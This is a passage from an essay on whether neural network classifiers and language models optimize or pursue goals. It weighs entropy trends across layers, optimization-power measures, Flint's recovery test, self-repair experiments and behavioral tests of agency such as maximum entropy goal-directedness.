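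In multiple-choice tests, they found something closer to a list of candidates. In roughly the first half of the network, the permitted answers A, B, C and D rose to the top of the ranking, and the later layers selected one of them. To check this causally, the team took an activation from a run in which the model was classifying a text as positive or negative, and inserted it into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the four letters when the activation was inserted at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted at a late one. So the division into two stages is real and affects the output. The experiment doesn't show how the later layers select an answer, and they might simply add up evidence for each letter.

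Entropy itself often rises during a model's computation. Ali and colleagues compared 12 language models and found that GPT models start with high entropy and gradually sharpen their predictions. In Llama models, entropy starts low, rises and stays high through a long middle stretch, and falls only at the end. Changes in entropy correlated closely with changes in the number of plausible next tokens (rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.88 in the four models they checked). They also found that phases in which the set of candidates grows usually matter more for performance on multiple-choice questions than phases in which it shrinks.

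In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models with up to 14 billion weights short family stories that ended mid-sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In every model, a layer about two-thirds of the way through put nearly all the probability on words for relatives. Entropy fell over the layers around this point, then rose again in the last few. The researchers suggest that the final layers may correct overconfidence. In one model, Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy on the longest stories reached 50% at intermediate layers but was only 10% at the output, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers think this may be partly because the model had learned to expect a different prompt format.

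The answer also depends on what one measures the entropy of. *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025) measured the entropy of the activations instead of the decoded predictions. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, it fell over the first three layers and then rose through the remaining layers.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for interpreting networks, describes predictions as usually diffuse in early layers and progressively narrower in later ones, with some exceptions. The exceptions matter for anyone who equates narrowing with optimization, because a Llama model would then be undoing its own optimization as its entropy climbs, and so would the final layers of most of the models that Curth and colleagues tested. The width of the distribution is more plausibly a by-product of whatever the layers are computing.

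### Learning a fact and bringing one about

Even a steady fall in entropy can come from learning about the world rather than changing it. Yudkowsky imagines a switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Setting it to save the world removes one bit of uncertainty, but so does looking at it, which doesn't change what happens to the world.

A raffle with 1,000 tickets shows the same thing at the classifier's scale. Reading out the winning number removes all 9.97 bits of uncertainty about the winner, and so does rigging the draw so that a friend wins. The two differ in what would have changed the result. The rigged draw would have had a different winner if the organizer had a different friend, while the honest announcement would have changed only if the draw had come out differently.

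A classifier narrows down the possible labels by inference, meaning that it reduces uncertainty about something that is already the case. If it gives "dog" a probability of 0.99, it does so because of the picture, not because dogs are better than cats. In selection by value, by contrast, a process settles on an outcome because the outcome scores well.

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that this distinction goes very deep. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses a result by John Wentworth, who showed how to turn any utility function u, which gives every outcome a numerical score, into a probability distribution. In base 2 it is

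q(x) = 2^u(x) ÷ (the sum of 2^u over all outcomes).

Choosing the action with the highest expected utility is then the same as choosing the one with the lowest cross-entropy relative to q. Training a classifier also lowers a cross-entropy, so maximizing expected utility and fitting probabilities begin to look like the same activity.

They share a formula, but they use it in opposite directions. Cross-entropy compares a distribution P of what happens with a distribution Q that serves as a model:

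−(P(x₁) log₂ Q(x₁) + P(x₂) log₂ Q(x₂) + …).

In training, P is fixed by the labelled pictures and gradient descent adjusts Q to fit it. In Wentworth's version, Q is fixed by the utility function and the agent acts so as to change P. The agent makes the world fit the model, while training makes the model fit the world. (The forward pass does neither, since its weights are fixed, although one can write its softmax step as the solution of a maximization problem.)

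Describing the forward pass as inference also has limits. Belrose and colleagues warn against reading the logit lens as a record of beliefs changing in response to evidence. A rational observer's beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction, but the logit lens at a given layer consistently underrates the same tokens. The late rise in entropy also fits this reading poorly, because an observer who handles evidence correctly becomes more certain on average. The final prediction is the safest part of the computation to call an inference.

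### Where the ordering comes from

A classifier's forward pass doesn't select a label by its value, even if value means accuracy. An ordering with the correct label on top exists, and training relies on it. But a new picture comes without a label, and the forward pass can't rank the possible labels by correctness without already having the correct one.

In the terms of the 2019 toy model, the 9.97 bits could have come from training or from the running network. Where training uses vastly more computation than running the result, Hubinger and colleagues expected training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of tuned heuristics. Their simplest example is tic-tac-toe, where a few rules give perfect play, so the player doesn't need to search. *Searching for Search* adds that a good representation can supply many bits with little computation. Master chess players remember positions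 as groups of pieces, which leaves them far fewer possibilities to consider, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. A classifier's features probably help it in a similar way, and gradient descent found those features before the classifier received the new picture.

Yudkowsky's remark about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, suggests the opposite. He said its programmers did their optimization once, but the machine had to optimize every game individually. A classifier also processes every picture individually, but what it does with each one differs from what Deep Blue did in each game. Deep Blue generated moves and scored the positions they led to, so it applied an ordering during the game. The classifier is more like Yudkowsky's Toyota Corolla, which is an optimized object because it serves its owner's purposes well.

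*Order-theoretic optimization*, a page from the same wiki as *Defining optimization*, defines optimization in terms of a system's states moving up an ordering over time, which need not reflect anyone's preferences. It warns readers not to assume that the system contains an optimizer, and counts a ball rolling downhill as optimization although nothing in the ball prefers to be lower. In this broad sense, there is little harm in saying that a classifier optimizes too, but that doesn't imply that the network has an objective.

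Without some restriction, an observer could choose the ordering after seeing the result. A classifier that called a cat a dog gets 9.97 bits if we decide afterwards that "dog" was its goal. Yudkowsky answers that a goal must shorten the description of what happens by more than the length of its own description. Naming one label out of 1,000 as the goal takes 9.97 bits, exactly as many as it saves on a single picture, so it fails this test. "The correct label" passes because it is stated once and used for every picture. But this only shows that the goal is a compact summary of what the classifier does, and "it names what is in the picture" is just as compact without mentioning a goal.

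### Repairing the measure

Several writers have tried to improve the formula. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which describes what would happen if the process did not act. Optimization power is then minus the logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the actual one. This solves the problem of the deep-sea fish, because classes that never come up can have a default probability of zero. If a default guess would be right 90% of the time, a correct answer counts as only 0.15 bits.

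Choosing the default is difficult. One commenter objected that no result would surprise an observer who knew everything, so nothing would count as an optimizer. Another replied that surprise should be measured against the assumption that no optimizer is present, whatever the observer actually knows. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* uses a reference agent as the baseline, such as one that never interferes with its surroundings, and measures how much better other agents do. It is unclear what doing nothing would mean for a classifier. It could print no label, give every class the same probability or always name the most common class, and each of these baselines leads to a different score.

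Another complaint is that the formula ignores how much better one outcome is than another. Reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best. The essay therefore considers a score based on the share of default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding a disaster that has no chance of happening can push this score as close to zero as one likes, because nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding the disaster. Wentworth's version has a different problem. Each extra bit is an extra unit of utility, so doubling all the utilities doubles the bits, even though it changes nobody's preferences.

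mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, turned such complaints into requirements. A measure should change continuously, and it should stay the same when one rescales the utilities or adds a constant to them. It should be zero if expected utility has not changed and larger whenever expected utility is higher. For a random mixture of two results, it should give the average of their scores. They proved that any measure meeting all of these is just expected utility in some choice of units, so it tells us nothing new.

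They also showed that Yudkowsky's measure can wrongly give a higher score to an action with lower expected utility. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. An action that always leads to the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A gamble with equal chances of the worst and best outcomes has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

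Their preferred alternative came from Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, and drops the requirement about mixtures. It measures the smallest change to the default distribution that would do as well as the process did. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose that the default is an even spread over 1,000 labels, that only the correct label has any value, and that a label is drawn according to the network's probabilities. A classifier that puts 0.99 on the correct label then scores about 6.6 bits. One that puts 0.99 on a wrong label scores slightly below zero, because it has done worse than chance.

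Garrabrant's measure distinguishes right outcomes from wrong ones, which entropy could not do, and it gives no credit for disturbance that achieves nothing. But the utility function still has to come from outside, and a lookup table with the same outputs would get the same 6.6 bits. mattmacdermott and Gietelink Oldenziel themselves doubted whether the search for such a formula was worthwhile, since utility may already be the right measure of optimization. All these formulas compare a result with a baseline. They don't measure whether the process would still have reached its target if something had pushed it off course, a condition that Flint's definition adds.

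## Whether the computation recovers when disturbed

In the 2020 essay *The ground of optimization*, Flint defines an optimizing system as one that moves from a wide range of starting points, called the basin of attraction, toward a small set of targets, and keeps doing so even when disturbed. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system because it rolls to the bottom from wherever it is placed, even if someone nudges it halfway. A billiard table is not, because although the balls also come to rest, moving one of them changes where they stop. A satellite isn't one either, since it stays in its new orbit after a push.

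The definition applies to a whole system, which includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on. Flint compares such systems on three scales:

- **Robustness** is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be, before it stops reaching its target.
- **Duality** is how clearly the system divides into an engine and an object of optimization. A robot moving a vase divides clearly, but a growing tree does not.
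- **Retargetability** is whether a tiny change would make the system reach a different target just as reliably. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, whereas no tiny change to a valley will make the ball roll to another place.

### Overwriting a number

Flint's main example from computing is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent. It minimizes (x² − 2)² by repeatedly moving its estimate x a small step against the slope:

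x → x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

If a programmer overwrites the estimate with another number while the program is running, the next step computes the slope at the new number and starts moving the estimate back toward √2. The program may need more steps, but it still gives the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote a variable they were using. A lookup table can't recover either, because if someone changes the answer after the table has retrieved it, the table outputs the changed answer.

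The program doesn't reach √2 from every starting estimate, although Flint says it can start from any number. If someone overwrites the estimate with −1, the program settles on −√2, and if they overwrite it with 100, each step overshoots by more than the last. This hardly weakens the definition, since Flint stresses that every basin of attraction is limited. The program also recovers only from changes to its estimate, and damage to its code would stop it from working.

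### A feedforward network that recovers

Flint devotes one line to neural networks, stating without argument that a feedforward network that identifies faces is an AI system but not an optimizing system. A network without loops can't return to an earlier step, but it can still correct an error if its later layers repeat the correction.

Newton's method shows how this could work. It also finds √2 by improving an estimate, and each step replaces x with the average of x and 2/x:

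x → (x + 2/x)/2.

If x is too large, 2/x is too small, so the average is usually much closer. Suppose a feedforward network starts from 1 and each of its six layers carries out one step. An ordinary layer can't divide exactly, but a few layers together can approximate the formula over a limited range. The table shows what happens if someone replaces layer 2's output with 3.

| After layer | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
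|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50000 | 1.50000 |
| 2 | 1.41667 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.41422 | 1.83333 |
| 4 | 1.41421 | 1.46212 |
| 5 | 1.41421 | 1.41500 |
| 6 | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |

If the network ended at layer 4, it would return 1.462, which is more than 3% too high. With six layers, it returns 1.41421. An error of e in one layer becomes e²/(2x) in the next, so errors shrink very quickly once they are small.

Some feedforward networks would not recover. Another network could approach √2 by adding the series 1 + 1/2 − 1/8 + 1/16 − …, one term per layer. If someone overwrote its running total, the later layers would add the same terms as before, and the whole error would reach the output. Both networks compute √2 without loops, but only the one that uses Newton's method passes the test. Flint's verdict therefore depends on what the layers of a face-recognition network have learned to do, not on the architecture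 alone.

A review posted under the essay argues that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because disturbing a system without pushing it out of its basin only gives it a new starting point. That is right for a ball in a valley, but not for a feedforward network. In a six-layer network, a value of 3 at the start can be corrected by all six layers, but only four remain if the value is 3 after layer 2. In a trained network, the remaining layers also have different weights from the earlier ones.

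### Removing layers

The crudest way to disturb a real network is to remove a layer. In a residual network, each block adds to a running total, as in a transformer. Removing a block is possible because the total can pass by the gap unchanged. According to *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016), removing one block from a 110-layer residual network has a negligible effect. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) reports that a residual network's error rises smoothly as one deletes more blocks or shuffles them further out of order. The error was still around 0.2 after 10 of 54 blocks were deleted.

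The paper's explanation is that the network behaves like a large group of shallower networks. A signal can go through each block or around it, so 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴ possible paths. Deleting ten blocks leaves 2⁴⁴ paths, about a thousandth of the original number but still about 18 trillion.

Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer of the transformer they tested was crucial. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighboring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but disturbing the first layer was catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

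Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, replaced the weights of one layer in GPT-2-Medium, which has 24 layers, with a copy of another layer's weights and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. The divergence was 0.036 for layers 4 and 5, but 2.60 for the first two layers. In every model tested, exchanging two layers changed the output no more than replacing one with a copy of the other.

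This tolerance has limits. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) removed eight layers from LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by repeatedly refining a whole passage. The model kept 94% of its score on a set of school mathematics problems when the method avoided removing consecutive layers, but only 40% when the method allowed consecutive layers to be removed.

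These results are good evidence of redundancy, but they don't show recovery. If ten members of a large committee stay home, the vote will usually come out the same way, even though nobody changed their vote to compensate. To show recovery, researchers have to find later layers that behave differently because of the disturbance.

### Repair after damage

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found such layers in a version of the language model Chinchilla with 7 billion weights. They gave it factual prompts, replaced one attention layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured how much each remaining layer added to the score of the model's original answer. When they disrupted attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. For middle layers, this kind of compensation offset about 70% of the loss in score. The researchers found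 this puzzling because such damage would never occur when the model was in use. The model had also been trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have taught it to compensate.

The clearest case of recovery is in GPT-2 small. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, which are units that run in parallel within an attention layer, do much of the copying of the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three, and the margin of "Mary" over "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads had raised their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held these heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the increase caused much of the recovery.

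The backups do not respond to just any damage. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much harm, the backups did not stand out from other heads. The backups therefore look more like spare parts for one job than a general ability to get around obstacles.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled individual heads in several models on ordinary text and found that the repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a normalization step that divides the activations by their overall size. Removing a head often reduces that size, so the division enlarges whatever is left. Some of the repair also came from neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a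 token's score and these neurons subtract 0.7, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3, because the neurons no longer have anything to cancel.

Rushing and Nanda had first assumed that self-repair served a purpose of its own, but concluded that much of it might be a by-product of other mechanisms. This doesn't explain all of it, because the backup heads retained about 80% of their increased effect when Gong and colleagues kept the normalization fixed. Rushing and Nanda also discuss the idea that the activations hold a provisional answer and each layer acts to reduce its remaining error. If so, a head would make a correction whenever one was still needed, and repair would require no special mechanism. They found evidence for this idea but also against it, since some heads seem to have no substitutes.

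### Pushing activations off course

Changing the activations themselves is closer to overwriting the estimate in Flint's program. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) moved a transformer's residual stream to a different point partway through a forward pass. The activations tended to return to their usual path, most reliably after disturbances in the middle layers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector to the residual stream and found that its effect faded over the following layers.

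Training produces at least some of this stability. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found regions where small changes to the activations hardly affect the output. Untrained models had no such regions, and the regions' boundaries became sharper with more training. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) disturbs an early layer and measures the effect near the end of the network, because the effect is known to be clearer with more layers in between. The Newton network also needs enough layers after the disturbance to recover.

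In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied where disturbed activations go by inserting artificial activations that matched the statistics of real ones into three recent language models. Real activations usually grow in size from layer to layer. The artificial ones often shrank at first, but after several more layers they grew at nearly the normal rate, which suggests that the models had moved them into regions more typical of real activations.

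However, real activations from different texts lay in separate basins, so a large enough push can move an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the activation at a single token into the basin for refusals made the model refuse a harmless request. The later layers did not restore the answer it would otherwise have given.

Layers can also correct each other when nobody has disturbed the network. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. They found that in five of seven model families, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer had added. When they strengthened or weakened one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, although it tolerates the loss of layers and has backup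 heads, so these kinds of robustness probably don't have a single cause.

### Redundancy, error correction or a goal

Together, the experiments on language models show both redundancy and error correction, but they provide much less evidence that the models are pursuing a goal. Error correction returns a computation to a familiar state. A system that pursued accurate answers should also tend to leave a familiar state when that state leads to a wrong answer.

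*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) bears on this difference. It tried to correct false answers by changing the activations at one layer while a model was generating text. A single change worked in 29.2% of cases at the first step, but in only 12.5% by the third. Changes at four steps in a row raised the rate to 33.3%. Wrong answers can therefore be stable too, which is hard to explain if the stability serves an objective of being right. (This experiment covers several forward passes, so the text already generated may also hold the model to its answer.)

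Finlayson and colleagues call the correction they found "passive dynamics". They compare it to a dead trout, whose body can move upstream in turbulent water because of its shape. The comparison fits the evidence well, since a network's layers can bring activations back to natural regions without scoring any outcomes.

For image classifiers, the deletion experiments show redundancy, but they don't show whether later layers correct disturbed activations. Flint may therefore be right that a particular face-recognition network is not an optimizing system, but would be wrong to claim that no feedforward network can be one.

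### The ball in the valley

A ball in a valley passes Flint's test, as do many other things that nobody would call intelligent. Flint accepts this and treats optimization as a matter of degree. If a robot stands in the valley and lifts the ball over any barrier, the system can recover from more kinds of disturbance, so it optimizes more strongly. A room with a thermostat also passes. If someone opens a window, the heating restores the temperature, and turning the dial gives the system a new target.

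Commenters extended the list to a metal bar whose temperature evens out and a black hole that draws in the matter around it. Flint agreed about the black hole and said that the definition was not yet a good account of agency. The review under the essay argues that the definition leaves out learning. An agent that learns can steer many different worlds toward its goal without knowing beforehand which one it is in. If we ignore this ability, pandemics and runaway global warming count as "optimization risks" alongside AI, although they need very different solutions. The objection doesn't refute the definition, but it makes recovery alone a poor reason to fear that a network has its own objective.

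A computation that fails the test may also still be optimization. One commenter described a program that minimizes a function by using algebra to find where its slope is zero, rather than by improving an estimate step by step. Flint conceded that most people would call this optimization and that the definition excludes it. If someone flips a bit during Gaussian elimination, a direct method for solving linear equations, the error grows instead of shrinking. A network that computed the best answer directly could fail in the same way.

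### A target that changes with the picture

A classifier has no single target, since the right label depends on the picture. According to an answer in the forum discussion *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, this kind of dependence makes a language model with only its basic training less like an optimizer than the Go program AlphaGo. A different prompt leads the model to do something completely different, while AlphaGo always tries to win.

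This objection is too broad as it stands, because it also applies to a square-root program that accepts any number. That program's target changes too when someone enters 3 instead of 2. The test has to keep the problem fixed and disturb only the intermediate values of the computation. For a classifier, that means changing the activations while leaving the input image the same.

In the Newton network, every layer contains the number 2, so the later layers can find √2 from almost any positive value. But a typical classifier receives the picture only at its first layer, and after that the activations are its only record of the picture. If someone replaces all the activations at one layer with those from a picture of a cat, the later layers have no information about the original dog. The classifier can recover only from disturbances that leave enough of that information intact.

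### Where the system ends

The result of the test also depends on how one describes the system. Flint's satellite fails because it does not return to its old orbit when disturbed. One commenter pointed out that if the target is a pile of wreckage on the ground, the satellite is much like a ball in a valley, since drag gradually brings it down. If the satellite has rockets that correct its course, it is an optimizing system for its orbit. Another commenter noted that one can make the basin as large as one likes, without enlarging the target, by adding unused variables to a program and having it set them all to zero.

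Flint does not count a capped bottle of water as an optimizing system, because the water just stays in the bottle and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in. A commenter objected that Flint had chosen to make the basin equal to the target, and imagined a cap that lets molecules in but not out. With that cap, the bottle would slowly collect the water in a sealed room. An ordinary cap would not do this even if the basin included the whole room, so Flint is right to exclude it.

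Flint's general answer is to analyze a complete physical system, such as the whole computer rather than just the numbers in it, without asking which part is the optimizer. A person needs a liver to earn money, but asking whether the liver optimizes for money is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting.

Under this answer, a forward pass can fail the test while a larger system containing it passes. In a single forward pass, a chess network turns a position into a move and then stops. Over a whole game against a weaker opponent, a strong network tends to reach a won position whatever the opponent does, and each of the opponent's moves is a disturbance. A face-recognition network might not recover from any change to its activations, but if its output steers a camera, the network and camera together can keep finding a person who moves out of view.

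## Goal-directedness judged from behavior

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe beliefs and desires to anything if doing so helps us predict its behavior. He called this the intentional stance and contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its makeup and the laws of physics. On this view, we can find out whether a system has a goal without examining its internals or disturbing it as in Flint's test.

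Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared the two stances on three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, which physics predicts directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A game-playing computer is much simpler to describe by its goal. They added that this holds even for AlphaGo's policy network, which can play Go at a high level without tree search, because a mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short.

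Under the intentional stance, the chess network among the six test systems has a goal even if it only recognizes patterns. Hubinger and colleagues would count it as an optimizer only if it searches.

### With the system and without it

Under a simpler behavioral definition, a system S optimizes for G if G is higher than it would be if S did not exist or its parts were scrambled. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, argued against this definition in 2018 with the bottle cap example that Hubinger and colleagues later borrowed. Without the cap, the water in the bottle would evaporate or spill, so the cap counts as an optimizer under this definition.

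Filan admitted that one could exclude the cap by requiring a description in terms of the goal to be simpler than a physical description. This requirement doesn't exclude his second counterexample, a person's liver, because livers are complicated. Without a liver the person would die and stop earning money, and it is hard to think of a change to the liver that would greatly increase the person's bank balance. Yet it seems wrong to say that the liver optimizes the bank balance.

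One commenter replied that the cap and the liver both come from real optimizers, a designer and evolution, so the definition at least picks out the products of optimization. Filan answered that this is still too broad, because it would imply that the earth's crust came from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns. The definition is also too broad when applied to the classifier. It counts the classifier as optimizing for correct labels if a photo album has more of them with the classifier than without it, and it would count a lookup table for the same reason.

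Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* shows that the definition can also exclude something that is optimizing. In one Frankfurt case, a thought experiment about moral responsibility, Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so, unaware that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot if she had decided against it. She seems responsible even though she could not have done otherwise. In Filan's version, a fairly good Go player considers possible moves and picks those that make winning more likely. Unknown to the player, the Go master Shin Jinseo is ready to take over if the player vanishes or starts to play badly. Without the player, their side would be more likely to win, so by the definition the player is not optimizing for a win.

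A commenter defended the definition by changing the goal. If the player only wanted their side to win, failing to let Shin play was a mistake, so perhaps they were optimizing for "winning by myself". If any goal were allowed, everything would be an optimizer of whatever it does, so the commenter would allow only simple goals. But the player does not know that Shin is there. The commenter raised this difficulty too, with the example of a woman who loves paintings and has overwhelming but false evidence that a button creates them, when it actually destroys them. If she presses it, an observer judging by results would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings. The observer has to know what she believes to get her goal right.

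### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's comparison into a probability. They treat a system either as an agent, which acts to achieve some goal, or as a device, which follows a rule from inputs to outputs. If both are equally likely beforehand, then

P(agent | behavior) = M_g ÷ (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over a collection of possible agents, and M_d is the same average over possible devices. The test that Langosco and colleagues applied to paths in a grid is a version of this.

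The original experiments compared two explanations for the path of a triangle on a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent headed for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with some rate of wrong steps. A device chose each move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 281 trillion different rules. The device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more probable when the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, and the agent explanation was about 900 times more probable when it went straight to the magenta balloon. A 66-step route to the blue balloon still counted as an agent's, even though 36 steps would have been enough, because the balloon was hard to reach. The device rule "turn when there is a wall in front" better predicted the path of a triangle that followed the walls, even though the triangle looked as if it wanted to avoid them.

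The result depends on which devices the observer considers. If any computer program may be a device, the observer can describe every agent as a device by writing a program that contains a planner and the agent's goal. This description is longer than the agent description by at most a fixed amount, which matters little when there is enough behavior to explain. Orseau and colleagues discuss limiting the problem by penalizing programs that take long to run. The line between agent and device then depends partly on how much the observer can compute.

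### Systems that would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, objected that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, so the method might call it an agent. They proposed calling a system an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

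Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the squares are icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose that an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese will start to choose left. It should also switch if the ice changes so that it usually slips.

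Further experiments show which of these things the mouse cares about for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which would show that its position matters only as a means to the cheese. If its choice no longer affects anything, it should stop adapting altogether. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, a procedure built from such experiments correctly identifies a system's decisions and goals.

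By this standard a thermostat is not an agent. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would go on switching it on in cold rooms. Its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies no longer change after training. An image classifier fits this pattern too. If the labels "cat" and "dog" swapped meanings, a trained classifier would keep giving the old answers, while a new round of training would produce one that gave the new answers. (A language model may be different, because someone can describe the change in the prompt.)

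This definition excludes the classifier, but it would also exclude some networks that search. A network that looked several moves ahead using fixed rules of chess would be a mesa-optimizer in the 2019 sense, but it would keep playing for checkmate even if checkmate started to count as a loss.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that Kenton's procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if the researcher has labelled some variables as "mechanisms", although the causes and effects are the same without the labels. The procedure also gives only a yes-or-no answer. The paper returns to Dennett's idea and proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a goal predicts behavior.

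To calculate it, one first chooses a decision D and a utility function U that the system might be optimizing. The next step is to work out what behavior U predicts. Real agents make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every average utility that a policy could achieve and, for each one, take the most random policy that achieves it. The randomness keeps the prediction from assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision in a situation s, these policies have the form

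π′(d | s) = exp(β u(d, s)) ÷ (exp(β u(d₁, s)) + … + exp(β u(dₙ, s))),

where u(d, s) is the expected utility of option d and n is the number of options. This is the same softmax function that a classifier uses in its last step. If β is zero, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability.

The last step is to find the policy π′ that best predicts the system's actual policy π, and to compare its predictions with random guessing:

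MEG(π) = max over π′ of E[ Σ ( log π′(D | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum covers all the system's decisions, and E is the average over the situations and choices that occur when the system follows π. Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, because halving β then gives the same predictions.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best predictor gives that move a probability of 0.8. The natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual move averages −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a predictor that guesses at random, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, and so does one that always avoids it, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

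In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues measured the goal-directedness of policies that were optimal for goals of different sizes. The score was 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 18.9 when it was four squares, since more policies do well at the easier four-square task. When the method searched for the best-fitting utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behavior better than the real one.

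### A perfect classifier

A classifier with 1,000 classes can be treated in the same way. The situation is the picture, the decision is the label, and the utility is 1 if the label is correct and 0 if it is not. The policies π′ then give the correct label a probability of

exp(β) ÷ (exp(β) + 999).

If the classifier is always right, the best predictor has an infinite β and gives the correct label a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. MEG is therefore 0 − log(1/1,000) = log 1,000, or about 6.91 nats. This equals 9.97 bits, the same as Yudkowsky's measure.

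This agrees with what MacDermott and colleagues proved about the measure. No policy can score more than the logarithm of the number of options, summed over its decisions, and a policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. They also proved that a system scores zero for any utility it can't affect, but this doesn't apply to a classifier, which can affect whether its label is correct by giving a different one. A perfect classifier reaches the maximum only if each picture has exactly one right label. If a picture shows a dog and a cat and either label counts as correct, a perfect classifier scores log 500, about 6.21. When there is one right label, a classifier that is right 70% of the time scores about 4.22, and one that is always wrong scores only 0.001, because choosing among the 999 wrong labels is hardly different from guessing among all 1,000.

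The lookup table also scores 6.91 if it stores the correct label for every picture. A chess network that always finds the single best of 30 legal moves scores 3.40 per move, and a thermostat scores at most 0.69 for each choice between on and off. Ten of the thermostat's choices can total 6.93, slightly more than the classifier scores on one picture. The bottle cap scores zero because it has only one option.

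Following Dennett, MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behavior, not whether the system searches. The goal "be correct" predicts a good classifier's labels far better than chance does, so a lookup table can get the highest possible score without refuting the measure. A network can therefore be goal-directed in this sense without optimizing internally. Conversely, a network that searches hard for the best plan but uses a badly wrong model of its surroundings could score close to zero for the objective it searches with.

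Even as a measure of Dennett's kind of goal, MEG is a lenient test of the classifier because it compares the goal only with random guessing. Orseau and colleagues compare it with a rival explanation, that the system is a device, and "it names what is in the picture" describes a device well. The score also depends on the utility function the observer picks. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. A classifier with thoroughly scrambled labels would therefore also get 6.91 for this kind of goal.

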